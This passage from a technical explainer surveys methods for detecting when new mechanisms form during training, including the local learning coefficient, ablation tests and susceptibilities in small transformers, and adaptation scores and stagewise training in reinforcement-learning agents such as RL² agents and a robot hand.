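If a change does not appear in the control run, the event caused it, but a new mechanism may still have formed. For example, longer inputs could lead a model to learn to retrieve distant information for the first time. Testing for a new mechanism requires measurements that do not depend on the training text, such as the loss on fixed held-out text, prefix-matching scores on random tokens and accuracy on new tasks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* uses simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures as evidence of a real reorganisation. Two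 of these measures, word length and vocabulary, describe the model's output, so they may change together for a simpler reason. Agreement between an output measure and an internal one is more convincing.

Researchers can test whether the model relies on the suspected mechanism by ablating the same heads before and after the change, and ablating random heads in the same layers for comparison. If removing the suspected heads lowers copying accuracy by 1 percentage point at the earlier checkpoint and 15 at the later one, while removing random heads lowers it by about 1 point at both, the model has come to depend on the suspected heads. The test should measure accuracy or the loss on relevant tokens, not the in-context learning (ICL) score.

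## Can a change be found without knowing which mechanism to look for?

Ablation tests require a list of suspected heads, and the prefix-matching score finds only induction heads. Developers who don't know what will form next need a measurement that doesn't assume a particular mechanism. One is POLCA, which groups examples by how their losses change along directions in weight space. Researchers have studied the local learning coefficient (LLC) more. It measures a model's effective complexity from the shape of the loss around its current weights. A model that gains a mechanism usually needs more of its weights to keep particular values, so its LLC should rise.

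### How fast the region of good weights shrinks

Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss. Some small changes to the weights raise the loss, while others make no difference. For a chosen tolerance ε, the nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a volume V(ε). For very small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. (The full formula also allows a factor that depends on the logarithm of 1/ε.) Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits of precision that the weights need to halve the tolerated loss. Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced the coefficient in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), building on Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which covers statistical models where many parameter settings give the same predictions.

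The table compares four minima of a model with two weights, x and y, each limited to values between −1 and 1.

| Loss | Shape | Area at ε = 0.01 | Area at ε = 0.0001 | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | Bowl | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| 100x² + 100y² | Steep bowl | 0.00031 | 0.0000031 | 1 |
| x² | Valley | 0.4 | 0.04 | 1/2 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | Flat-bottomed bowl | 0.37 | 0.037 | 1/2 |

In the valley, y can take any value, so the region of good weights is a strip that gets narrower, but not shorter, as the tolerance falls. When the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, the strip's area falls by a factor of 10 and the bowl's by a factor of 100. The steep bowl's region is smaller than the ordinary bowl's at each tolerance, but shrinks at the same rate. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore advise against thinking of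 the coefficient as the breadth of a basin.

Each weight contributes ½ if the loss rises with its square, ¼ if the loss rises with its fourth power, and nothing if the loss doesn't depend on it. The usual measures of curvature use second derivatives, which are all zero at the minimum of the flat-bottomed bowl, just as they would be if neither weight affected the loss.

### Sampling around a checkpoint

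Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Researchers instead start from a checkpoint and take many small steps. Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on a batch of data, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during sampling − loss at the checkpoint),

where nβ sets how strongly the loss resists the noise. If the pull is negligible and nβ is 100, sampling raises the average loss by 0.01 in the bowl and by 0.005 in the valley. Multiplying by 100 gives 1 and ½, the correct coefficients. When more directions are unconstrained, the noise can move the weights further without raising the loss.

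*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports that this method recovered the true coefficient in deep linear networks, where its value is known from theory. The true value for transformers is unknown.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient in a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. They smoothed the curve and looked for plateaus, where the coefficient briefly stops rising or falling. They used the plateaus to divide training into five stages, then searched each stage for changes in structure or behaviour.

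| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learned common phrases and began to use token positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads developed |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
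| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No significant change found |

They did the same for a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that had to work out linear functions from examples.

| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learned to predict about zero, regardless of the examples |
| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learned from the examples |
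| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Became less accurate on unusually large inputs |
| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Remained fragile on such inputs, while many normalisation weights went to zero |
| 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | No significant change found |

The regression model's third and fourth stages are the best evidence for the method. Over 280,000 steps, the loss improved by only 0.12 while the coefficient fell by 56, and the model became unreliable on large inputs. Two common curvature measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. The stages were also repeatable. All five regression stages and the first four language-model stages appeared in each of five seeds, though in three seeds the last language-model stage split in two.

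But the coefficient does not always rise when a new mechanism forms. It fell slightly while the previous-token heads were developing. Hoogland and colleagues cannot fully explain the decreases, though they suspect that vanishing normalisation weights account for part of the fall in the regression model. A stage is also not necessarily a phase change. The stage in which induction heads formed took up 17% of training, so its boundaries are weak evidence of how abruptly the heads formed.

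### One head at a time

The coefficient of a whole model does not show where a change happened. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore estimated the coefficient of one head at a time in the same language model, sampling that head's weights and keeping all others fixed. The coefficients of the 16 heads followed similar curves at first, then diverged. A clustering algorithm given only these curves sorted the heads into the same types as a classification based on their behaviour. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction, had low coefficients, while heads that had memorised many phrases had high ones.

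The sampling can also use a particular kind of text. The two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on ordinary training data, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code. When Wang and colleagues ablated that head, the predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

This approach also led to a mechanism that nobody had described. Wang and colleagues measured each head's coefficient on text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only simple patterns. The coefficient fell unexpectedly far in some first-layer heads that specialised in phrases. Blocking the information passing between particular heads indicated that these first-layer heads had begun to help a second-layer head match nested brackets. The coefficient narrowed the search, but the blocking tests were needed to establish what the heads were doing.

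### Why a general method can fade

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used the coefficient to study this fading in transformers trained on a fixed set of linear functions, as in the experiments by Raventós and colleagues. With 16 to 128 training tasks, the models first behaved more like ridge regression, the general method, and then came to rely on identifying tasks from training.

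In Bayesian statistics, the solution with the lowest value of approximately

n × loss + λ × log n

is favoured after n samples. Suppose identifying known tasks lowers the loss by 0.01 but has a coefficient 20 higher. The general method wins until n/log n reaches 20/0.01 = 2,000, which happens at about 20,000 samples. This is the same kind of trade-off as in the theory of Wurgaft and colleagues, but with a complexity measure that researchers can estimate from the weights.

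The estimates partly support the explanation. Among finished models that identified known tasks, the coefficient rose with the number of tasks and exceeded the general method's coefficient at around the number where fading began. But it unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 tasks. The theory also implies that the general method should always be replaced eventually, but models trained on 362 or more tasks kept using it until training ended. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and Carroll and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

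Carroll and colleagues also used a detector that needs only the models' outputs, not samples of their weights. They recorded the predictions of every checkpoint from every run on the same 512 sequences, then applied principal component analysis, as Olsson and colleagues did to per-token losses. The second principal component correlated with the difference between identifying known tasks and the general method, although the analysis used neither ideal predictor. Runs with an intermediate number of tasks curved towards the general method before turning away. However, the analysis combined many runs, and a developer with a single run could not make the same comparison.

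### Which text a head responds to

A susceptibility measures how a component of the model would respond if some kind of text became slightly more common in the training data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, showed how to estimate it without retraining, from the same kind of sampling as the LLC. For a component C and one token in its context,

χ = −Cov(rise in overall loss when only C's weights vary, loss on that token − overall loss),

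where Cov is the covariance over the sampled weights. After the values are standardised, a negative χ means that changes to a head which harm prediction in general also tend to make this token less likely. The head therefore probably helps to predict the token. A positive χ suggests that the head works against it.

In the 3-million-parameter language model, each token has 16 such values, one per head. Baker and colleagues found that the patterns in these values separated the induction heads from heads that predict memorised phrases. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement at four checkpoints and plotted tokens with similar values close together. As the induction circuit formed, tokens that an induction head could predict moved away from the others. Spaces and line breaks formed another distinct group, which led the team to find a previously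 unnoticed structure for counting them. The plots were broadly similar in four seeds.

These differences are subtle. At the end of training, 95% of the variation in susceptibilities lay along a single direction, which mostly reflects whether the heads as a whole favour or suppress a token. The remaining 5% still contains information about induction. In *Patterning* (2026), reweighting a small language model's training data along the second main direction could make the induction circuit form earlier or later. Because this was an intervention, it is stronger evidence than a match between two curves.

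*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied susceptibilities to the 14-million-parameter Pythia model and found 510 interpretable groups of tokens, including groups for grammatical patterns, code and mathematical notation. Half of the groups matched features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split a model's internal activity into simpler parts.

### A test with a billion parameters

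Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran the most direct test at larger scale in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how the one-billion-parameter Pythia model closes nested brackets. They first identified a circuit of 26 attention heads and MLP layers using interventions alone. They then measured the shape of the loss around each of the model's 144 heads and MLP layers at all 154 checkpoints, and compared changes in shape with changes in the effect of ablating that component.

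The two measures of shape are total steepness, which adds up the curvature in all directions, and the number of constrained directions, which is close to what the LLC is meant to measure. The table gives median rank correlations between changes from one checkpoint to the next, after adjusting for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step.

| Measure of shape | Ablation effect it was compared with | Correlation |
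|---|---|---|
| Total steepness | The same component's | 0.51 |
| Total steepness | The median of all components | 0.50 |
| Total steepness | A random other component's | 0.26 |
| Count of constrained directions | The same component's, outside the circuit | 0.47 |
| Count of constrained directions | The same component's, inside the circuit | 0.09 |

Total steepness mostly followed a trend shared by the whole model, so it would be a poor guide to which component had changed. The count was more specific to each component, but it barely tracked the growing importance of the components in the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component can gain influence by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained, which leaves the count unchanged. A detector based on the count could therefore miss that a mechanism is getting stronger after it has begun to form.

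These results come from one model and one artificial task, which the model learned gradually and only partially, reaching 59.5% accuracy. They therefore do not show how the coefficient behaves during an abrupt change in a large model. On natural text with brackets, the correlation between components' estimated coefficients and ablation effects at the final checkpoint fell from 0.64 to 0.16. Ji and colleagues also cite applications of the coefficient and related methods to models with up to 9 billion parameters, but these had no independently identified mechanism to check against.

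### Settings and cost

The estimate depends on how the sampler is set up. If the loss is quadratic, a direction with curvature μ contributes

½ × a/(1 + a), where a = nβ × μ/γ

and γ is the strength of the pull towards the checkpoint. For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to 21.7 and γ to 100. With these settings, a direction in which the loss rises as x² (a curvature of 2) contributes 0.15 instead of ½, while one a hundred times as steep contributes 0.49. The exact coefficient ignores steepness, but the practical estimate does not. A change in the estimate may therefore reflect a change in steepness alone.

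A weaker pull reduces this distortion but lets the weights wander. They may reach a region of lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. Ji and colleagues found that standard settings moved each weight in Pythia by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the same solution. When they made the pull strong enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected little besides the pull. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) also criticises the pull as ad hoc and proposes a different measure of local volume that needs fewer samples. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) keeps the coefficient but uses a sampler that adapts its step sizes.

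The definition applies to a minimum of a prediction loss, but a model in mid-training is usually not at a minimum, and agents trained on reward need an adapted version. The stage boundaries also depend on choices such as checkpoint spacing and the amount of smoothing.

Hoogland and colleagues expect an estimate to take between 100 and 10,000 sampling steps, each using about as much compute as a training step. They used 4,000 per checkpoint for the language model, and the whole curve took about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor. With 4,000 sampling steps per checkpoint and batches as large as in training, estimates for all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model would take more than four times as much compute as its 143,000-step training run. Estimates for a dozen checkpoints would take about a third as much as the run. Smaller batches or fewer samples would reduce this. With fewer samples,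 additional runs of the small language model took only about two hours each on Google's TPU chips.

### The case for using it anyway

Hoogland and colleagues accept that once the coefficient has shown a change, someone still has to find out what changed. They argue that this division of labour is reasonable because tests built for a known mechanism require understanding it in advance. They expect only large changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to produce separate stages in the whole model's curve. They see measurements of single heads and particular kinds of text as the way to find smaller changes.

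Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the estimates are accurate for transformers, but they have reason to believe that the order is right, so that a head with a higher estimate has a higher coefficient. A developer comparing checkpoints needs little more than the correct order, provided the sampler behaves similarly at each checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues warn that settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier, so developers have to test the settings at several checkpoints before trusting the curve.

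The stages in small models and the discovery of the bracket-matching mechanism support using the coefficient to decide where to look more closely, but not yet to warn of transitions. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have mostly matched changes in the coefficient to known events after training, and nobody has yet used it to predict a transition in advance.

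## How can learning within an episode be detected in a reinforcement-learning agent?

A reinforcement-learning agent chooses actions instead of predicting tokens, so researchers can't compare its loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. They can instead compare its reward early and late in an episode. If reward rises while the weights stay fixed, the agent may have learned something about its surroundings. But reward can also rise for other reasons, and an agent can earn a high reward without learning anything during the episode.

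### How an agent learns with its weights fixed

To learn from experience while its weights stay fixed, an agent has to change in some other way. A recurrent network does this by updating its internal state at every step. It also needs information about what it did and what followed.

Two groups published this design in 2016, and both intended their agents to learn within an episode. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues gave a recurrent network its last action and last reward as extra inputs. They trained it on a long series of episodes, each with a new task, and reset its internal state before each episode. They froze the weights for testing.

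One task was a two-armed bandit, a kind of slot machine with two levers. Each lever paid out with an unknown probability that stayed the same for 100 pulls. After 20,000 training episodes, the network, with its weights frozen, did better on new bandits than two standard hand-designed methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, but worse than the Gittins index, the optimal method for this problem. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, performance fell to chance.

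Another task copied a 1949 experiment with monkeys. The agent repeatedly chose between two pictures, whose left and right positions varied. The same picture brought a reward throughout the episode. The agent's first choice had to be a guess, but from the second choice on, a successfully trained agent always picked the rewarded picture, even though it had never seen either picture in training. With the better of two architectures, 43% of training runs reached this level.

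In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) let an agent attempt the same task more than once. Here, a trial is one attempt, and an episode is the whole series of attempts, during which the agent keeps its memory. (Duan and colleagues use the two words the other way round.) Their agent had two trials to find a target in a maze, and its internal state was reset only before the next maze. Training maximised the total reward from both trials, so the agent could get more reward by remembering where the target was.

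In new mazes, the average successful path fell from 52.4 steps in the first trial to 39.1 in the second. The agent lost 0.04 in reward per step, so the shorter path raised its reward by about 0.53. In three further trials, which training had not included, the paths lengthened slightly to between 42.6 and 43.9 steps. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly between runs with different starting weights.

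### An adaptation score

According to Hoppmann and Scholz, researchers rarely define their measures of adaptation mathematically, which makes fair comparisons difficult. A simple definition, modelled on the ICL score, is

adaptation score = average reward late in an episode − average reward early in it,

with the weights fixed and the result averaged over many environments. Developers should decide which trials count as early and late before they see the results.

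Suppose one arm of a bandit pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and the left arm is the better one in 80% of tasks. An agent that always pulls the left arm earns an average of

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

per pull. It earns much more than the 0.50 from choosing at random, but its adaptation score is zero.

An ideal learner also starts with the left arm, because the odds are 4 to 1 that it is better. Each result then changes the odds by a factor of four. One failure on the left arm makes the odds even, and a second failure makes the right arm the better choice. The table compares the first pull with the tenth.

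| Agent | Reward on first pull | Reward on tenth pull | Adaptation score | Score when the right arm is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Always pulls left | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal learner | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.57 |

Over ten pulls, the ideal learner averages 0.75. If an agent first adopts the habit of pulling left and later learns to adapt, its reward rises by 0.18 at the first change and only 0.07 at the second. A developer who watched only the reward would pay more attention to the first change, even though only the second involves learning within an episode. The last column suggests that a better test is to measure the score separately in environments where the usual choice is wrong.

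The score can also exaggerate learning, because a good learner may give up early reward to gain information. Wang and colleagues trained an agent on a bandit with 11 arms and five pulls per episode. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the others paid 1. The eleventh never paid more than 1, but the amount indicated which arm paid 5. The agent learned to pull the eleventh arm first, for an average of 0.55, and then collect 5 on each remaining pull.

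The learner's adaptation score from the first pull to the last is 4.45. An agent with only one pull could earn an average of 1.4 by trying any of the first ten arms. Relative to that average, the information was worth 3.6 per pull. The other 0.85 of the score comes from the learner choosing a first pull that earns less than 1.4 on average.

### When a fixed choice is better than learning

A score of zero does not mean that training has failed. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, calculated when an agent should learn and when it should make the same choice every time. In their bandit, one arm always pays 0. The other arm's average payout, μ, differs between tasks and follows a normal distribution with a mean of −1. Single payouts vary randomly around μ. If the agent has T pulls and spends the first n on the uncertain arm, its expected total reward is

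−n + E[(T − n) × μ × P(μ̂ > 0)],

where μ̂ is its estimate of μ after those n pulls and E is the average over tasks. The first term is the cost of exploring. The second is the benefit of staying with the uncertain arm if it looks profitable.

If single payouts did not vary, one pull would be enough to learn μ. In that case, if μ has a standard deviation of 1 across tasks, the uncertain arm is better in 16% of tasks, and trying it is worthwhile if the agent has more than about 13 pulls. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the uncertain arm is better in only 2% of tasks, and the agent needs about 237 pulls for trying it to be worthwhile. Variation in single payouts makes learning slower and less worthwhile.

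Lange and Sprekeler found that recurrent agents trained on many versions of this bandit behaved much as the theory predicts. They also trained 1,000 networks with different seeds on a version near the boundary, where learning was only slightly better than the fixed choice. Some never tried the uncertain arm, while others explored and learned. Away from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted a similar strategy. Testing one agent trained near the boundary therefore reveals little about how another run with the same settings will turn out.

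Episode length also affects whether agents adapt within an episode. In a grid world with three rewards, agents trained on short episodes kept walking to a small reward in a fixed position, while agents trained on longer episodes searched for larger rewards whose positions varied. Neither did well when episodes were much longer or shorter than in training, so developers should first measure adaptation at the episode length used in training.

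### A robot hand that adjusts to its surroundings

Unlike the 2016 studies, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) aimed to make a human-like robot hand manipulate a Rubik's Cube. The reward contained no term for learning. The agent gained reward for progress towards the next position, received 5 for reaching it and lost 20 for dropping the cube. Learning within an episode was still unsurprising, because the method builds on RL² and the team gave the agent a recurrent network expecting memory to help.

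They trained the agent entirely in simulation. Because no simulation matches a real hand exactly, they varied the simulated physics, using a method they call automatic domain randomisation. Training starts with a single environment. The program widens the range of a property, such as the cube's size, when the agent does well at the edge of that range, and narrows it when the agent does badly there. By the end of training, the cube's width varied from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared.

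OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) argues that a network of limited size cannot memorise a solution for every environment, and that no single way of handling the cube works in all of them, so the network has to find out which environment it is in. Its inputs are the goal, the positions of the fingertips, and the position and orientation of the cube. It does not receive its reward as an input, so it can learn about the environment only from how the cube and fingers move.

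Akkaya and colleagues tested this in 10,000 simulated runs, recording how long the hand took for each of 50 successive cube flips and how often it failed. Without interference, the time per flip fell by roughly 1.6 seconds, to about 4 seconds. In separate experiments, they made one of three changes after the 10th flip and again after the 30th.

| Change | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Wiped the agent's memory | Flips became slower, then faster again. Failures stayed close to zero. |
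| Drew new values for the physics | Flips became slower, then faster again. Failures were more common than after the memory reset. |
| Disabled a random joint | Failures jumped, then gradually became rarer. |

The memory reset is the best evidence of learning because it leaves the physics and the position of the cube unchanged, so any slowdown must come from the loss of stored information. When the physics changed instead, the agent still had its memory, but the information in it was out of date. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the agent failed more often because it kept acting in ways that suited the old physics.

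The slowdown after a memory reset was much smaller than the initial delay. Each run began with the cube in a random position, but by the tenth flip the hand had moved it into a convenient one. Part of the early improvement therefore came from the cube's better position, though an adaptation score would have counted the whole improvement as learning.

Agents with a joint that broke during the run never quite caught up with agents whose joint was broken from the start. Akkaya and colleagues say the agents' memory may have become less adjustable after ten successful flips, or the agents may have had less time to learn about the broken joint.

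Akkaya and colleagues also had to prevent failed runs from making an agent appear to learn when it hadn't. Suppose an agent that never learns takes 4 seconds per cube flip in easy environments and 8 in hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Its average is 6 seconds at first. If every run in a hard environment then ends with a dropped cube, the average falls to 4 seconds without any learning. They therefore averaged times only over runs that reached 50 flips and reported failures separately. This keeps the set of environments constant, but the times describe only environments the agent could handle.

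All these tests took place in simulation. On the real hand, the agent also seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a run, but the team did not measure this.

### What the memory contains

Akkaya and colleagues also trained a small separate network to predict, from the agent's internal state, whether a property of the cube, such as its size, was above or below average. At the start of a run, the predictions were close to guessing. After the agent had handled the cube for a few seconds, accuracy rose to more than 80% for size but stayed between 50% and 60% for mass. The agent probably stores mainly what the task requires, since size affects how the hand must turn the cube's faces more than mass does.

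In a simpler task with a solid block, a similar prediction of size was 68% accurate for an agent trained on a narrow range of environments and 83% for one trained on the widest range. This fits the hypothesis that variety leads to learning, but the second agent had also trained for much longer. A successful prediction shows only that the state contains the information, so the memory reset is still needed to show that the agent uses it.

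Akkaya and colleagues use "meta-learning" to mean learning about the physics of the environment, also called online system identification, which is a narrower ability than learning a new task. Alver and Precup (2021) argue in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* that the internal state of such agents acts as a belief about which task they face. If so, the agents' learning would be a form of task identification.

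One test compared an ordinary RL² agent with a control agent that could not learn within an episode. The control agent's memory was wiped after every trial, but from the second trial onwards it was told which task it was in. On a bandit where one of two arms always paid 1 and the other always paid 0, both agents earned an average of 9.5 over ten pulls, because each guessed on the first pull and was right on the other nine. In a corridor with a goal at one end or the other, both agents searched for the goal in the first trial and walked straight to it in the second.

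The ordinary agent therefore needed to remember only which task it was in. This is weak evidence about agents in general, because each environment had only two tasks and nothing else to learn. The control agent also shows a flaw in the adaptation score, which can be positive even when an agent has learned nothing. Its reward rises from 0.5 on the first pull to 1 on the last, giving it a score of 0.5, because it was told the answer.

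### Adapting to thousands of new games

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent faced a much wider range of tasks. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained it in a simulated three-dimensional world where objects can turn into other objects under certain conditions. For example, a yellow sphere near a black cube might disappear and leave a purple cube. The rules differ between tasks, and the agent may not see all of them, so it often has to experiment. In training, it had one to six trials per task. The agent kept its memory between trials, but the environment returned to its initial state, so objects left in useful places could not help it later.

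Bauer and colleagues measured adaptation by the reward in the last trial of an episode. They compared episodes of one trial with episodes of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials, and expressed each result relative to that of an agent trained further on the test tasks. Scoring only the last trial avoids the problem with the 11-armed bandit, because a poor result in an exploratory first trial does not raise the agent's score.

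The agent improved with more trials on more than 80% of 1,000 tasks it had not seen in training. With a single trial, it did as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so its later gains did not come from a weaker start. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its score rose with the number of trials about as steeply as human players' scores did. The absolute scores are harder to compare, partly because the players reported lag in the game.

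A recurrent network without attention failed to adapt in this world, but adding attention over its past states recovered most of the transformer's performance. The number of training trials also limited how long agents kept improving. Agents trained with up to six trials stopped improving after 13 trials. Agents trained with up to 24 trials and given a longer memory kept adapting in episodes that lasted more than half an hour.

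Most of the test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so the 80% figure shows learning within one broad family of tasks. One of the hand-designed tasks required the player to use one object as a tool to move another, which almost never happens in the training tasks. Humans could solve it, but the agent could not.

### Controls for a positive score

If an agent has a positive adaptation score, four controls help to establish whether it has learned:

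- **Reset the memory.** Wipe the agent's internal state partway through the episode and leave the environment exactly as it is. If the agent had been relying on what it learned, its reward should drop and then recover.
- **Shuffle the rewards.** Show the agent the rewards from a different environment, but score it on the rewards it really earns. On a bandit where each arm is equally likely to be the better one, a learner's reward should fall to the level of guessing. This control would not work on the robot hand, because its network receives no reward. Changing the physics partway through is a better test for such an agent.
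- **Use unseen environments.** Include some from outside the range used in training. Wang and colleagues found that agents trained on bandits with linked arms, where one arm's payout probability determines the other's, did worse on bandits with independent arms. Alver and Precup cite a simulated ant robot that had learned to walk forwards and could not adapt when the task was to walk backwards.
- **Separate learning from newly visible information.** Start early and late trials from equivalent positions, and check that the agent's observations do not reveal more about the task as the episode goes on. Then compare the agent with one that has no memory but knows the hidden facts from the start. If the two perform equally well late in the episode, the agent may only have identified which known situation it was in.

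## Do reinforcement-learning agents change abruptly when such abilities form?

An agent's behaviour can change in abrupt stages even if the agent never learns anything within an episode, so evidence of such stages in reward-trained agents does not show that within-episode learning also develops abruptly. Researchers have good evidence of abrupt stages in small agents, but very little on how within-episode learning develops during training.

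### A mouse, some cheese and three policies

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues trained agents to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In 40% of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it was equally likely to be in any cell. Reaching the cheese on move T earned a reward of 0.98^(T−1), so cheese ten moves away was worth at most 0.83.

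The agents kept to one policy (a rule for choosing actions) for a long stretch of training, then switched fairly quickly to a better one. Elliott and colleagues tracked each agent's regret, which is the best possible average reward minus the agent's average reward. Regret stayed nearly level between switches and fell sharply at each one. The local learning coefficient (LLC), the measure of effective complexity used earlier for language models, rose sharply at the same points. Here they estimated the LLC from the shape of the regret instead of the prediction loss.

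| Policy | What the agent does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| Corner | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Cheese | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The means come from 25 runs with different seeds. Elliott and colleagues chose these settings because they produced the largest share of runs with two switches, so the results do not show how common such stages are in general.

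### When a better policy becomes worth its complexity

Elliott and colleagues had predicted falling regret and rising complexity from theory. They extended singular learning theory to rewards and proved that an idealised Bayesian learner weighs regret against the LLC, as in the trade-off with loss that Carroll and colleagues used to explain fading. After n episodes, the learner switches from a simple policy to a more complex one with lower regret, where

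n / log n = δλ / δG.

Here δλ is the increase in the LLC and δG is the reduction in regret.

The gridworld is simple enough to work out an example. The corner policy reaches the cheese only if the cheese lies above the mouse, to its left, or both. When both positions are random, that is true of 4,235 of the 14,520 possible arrangements, or 29%. Including the episodes with cheese in the corner raises the corner policy's success rate to about 58%. Switching to the cheese policy lowers regret by about 0.373 and raises the mean LLC by about 203. The ratio of the LLC increase to the regret decrease is 544, which n / log n reaches at about 4,600 episodes.

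If 6% of episodes had randomly placed cheese instead of 60%, the switch would lower regret by a tenth as much. The idealised learner would then switch after about 60,000 episodes, 13 times as many as at 60%.

The experiments support the direction of the formula's prediction, but the formula does not predict when a real agent will switch. In the run that Elliott and colleagues show in detail, the agent had not learned to go straight to the cheese after 2,000 updates. Each update used a batch of episodes, so by then it had probably seen many more than 4,600 of them. Nobody has established how the idealised learner relates to training by gradient descent. The main theorem also relies on a condition that holds in deterministic environments but may fail where outcomes are random.

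### Skipped policies and hidden changes

Some agents never adopted the corner policy. Elliott and colleagues tested twelve combinations of discount factor and share of random cheese positions, with 14 or 15 seeds for each. With a discount factor of 0.99 and at least 60% random positions, every agent went directly from drifting to the cheese policy. With a discount factor of 0.98 and 70% random positions, only some did.

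The discount probably matters because it determines how much reward an agent loses by arriving late. Arriving ten moves late reduces the reward by 26% with a discount of 0.97, but by only 10% with 0.99. The corner policy mostly saves time compared with drifting, so at 0.99 it offers little extra reward for its complexity. A developer therefore cannot treat a missing stage as a sign that training has failed, or expect the same number of stages after changing a setting.

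In every run, the LLC also drifted downwards while the agent followed the cheese policy, although the agent's behaviour and regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think training was simplifying how the agent represented the same policy. Tests of behaviour would miss this change, but a detector that responded to any movement in the LLC would flag it even though the agent had learned nothing new.

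Whether a developer detects the second switch also depends on the test environments. When the cheese is in the corner, the corner and cheese policies both take a shortest path, so a developer who tested agents only in such episodes would miss the switch.

None of these agents could learn within an episode. Elliott and colleagues used a network design that normally includes a recurrent memory, but replaced it with a feedforward network. The agent chooses each move using only the current picture of the grid, so the same picture always produces the same move probabilities. The picture also shows where the cheese is, so the agent has nothing to find out. The study is good evidence that reward training can proceed in stages, but it can't show whether learning within an episode emerges as one of those stages.

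### When AlphaZero acquired chess concepts

Larger game-playing agents also pick up some knowledge quickly. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used probes, small models trained to read a human concept, such as the balance of pieces, from a network's internal activity. The results are evidence that the network acquired human knowledge of chess as it trained.

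According to The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts*, a news report on the study, AlphaZero first learned the value of the pieces and then acquired basic opening knowledge in a short burst. It refined that knowledge over hundreds of thousands of further steps. The researchers compared the burst to phase transitions in language models. The change was fast enough to make the comparison reasonable, but as with the robot hand's memory, a successful probe does not show that AlphaZero uses the information.

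*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) used probes and tests of play to study a version of AlphaZero for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The program began to do better on the tests of play about halfway through training. The network's partial information about the bridge, a pair of stones that the opponent cannot separate, suddenly came together as a usable concept about 60% of the way through. The program played strongly by the end of training but still had gaps in other concepts, and it made pointless moves in 25% of the tests designed to provoke them.

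In both games, training stored the knowledge in the weights. The program did not have to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game as it played, so these results are also about stages of training, not learning within an episode.

### Agents that learn from their own history

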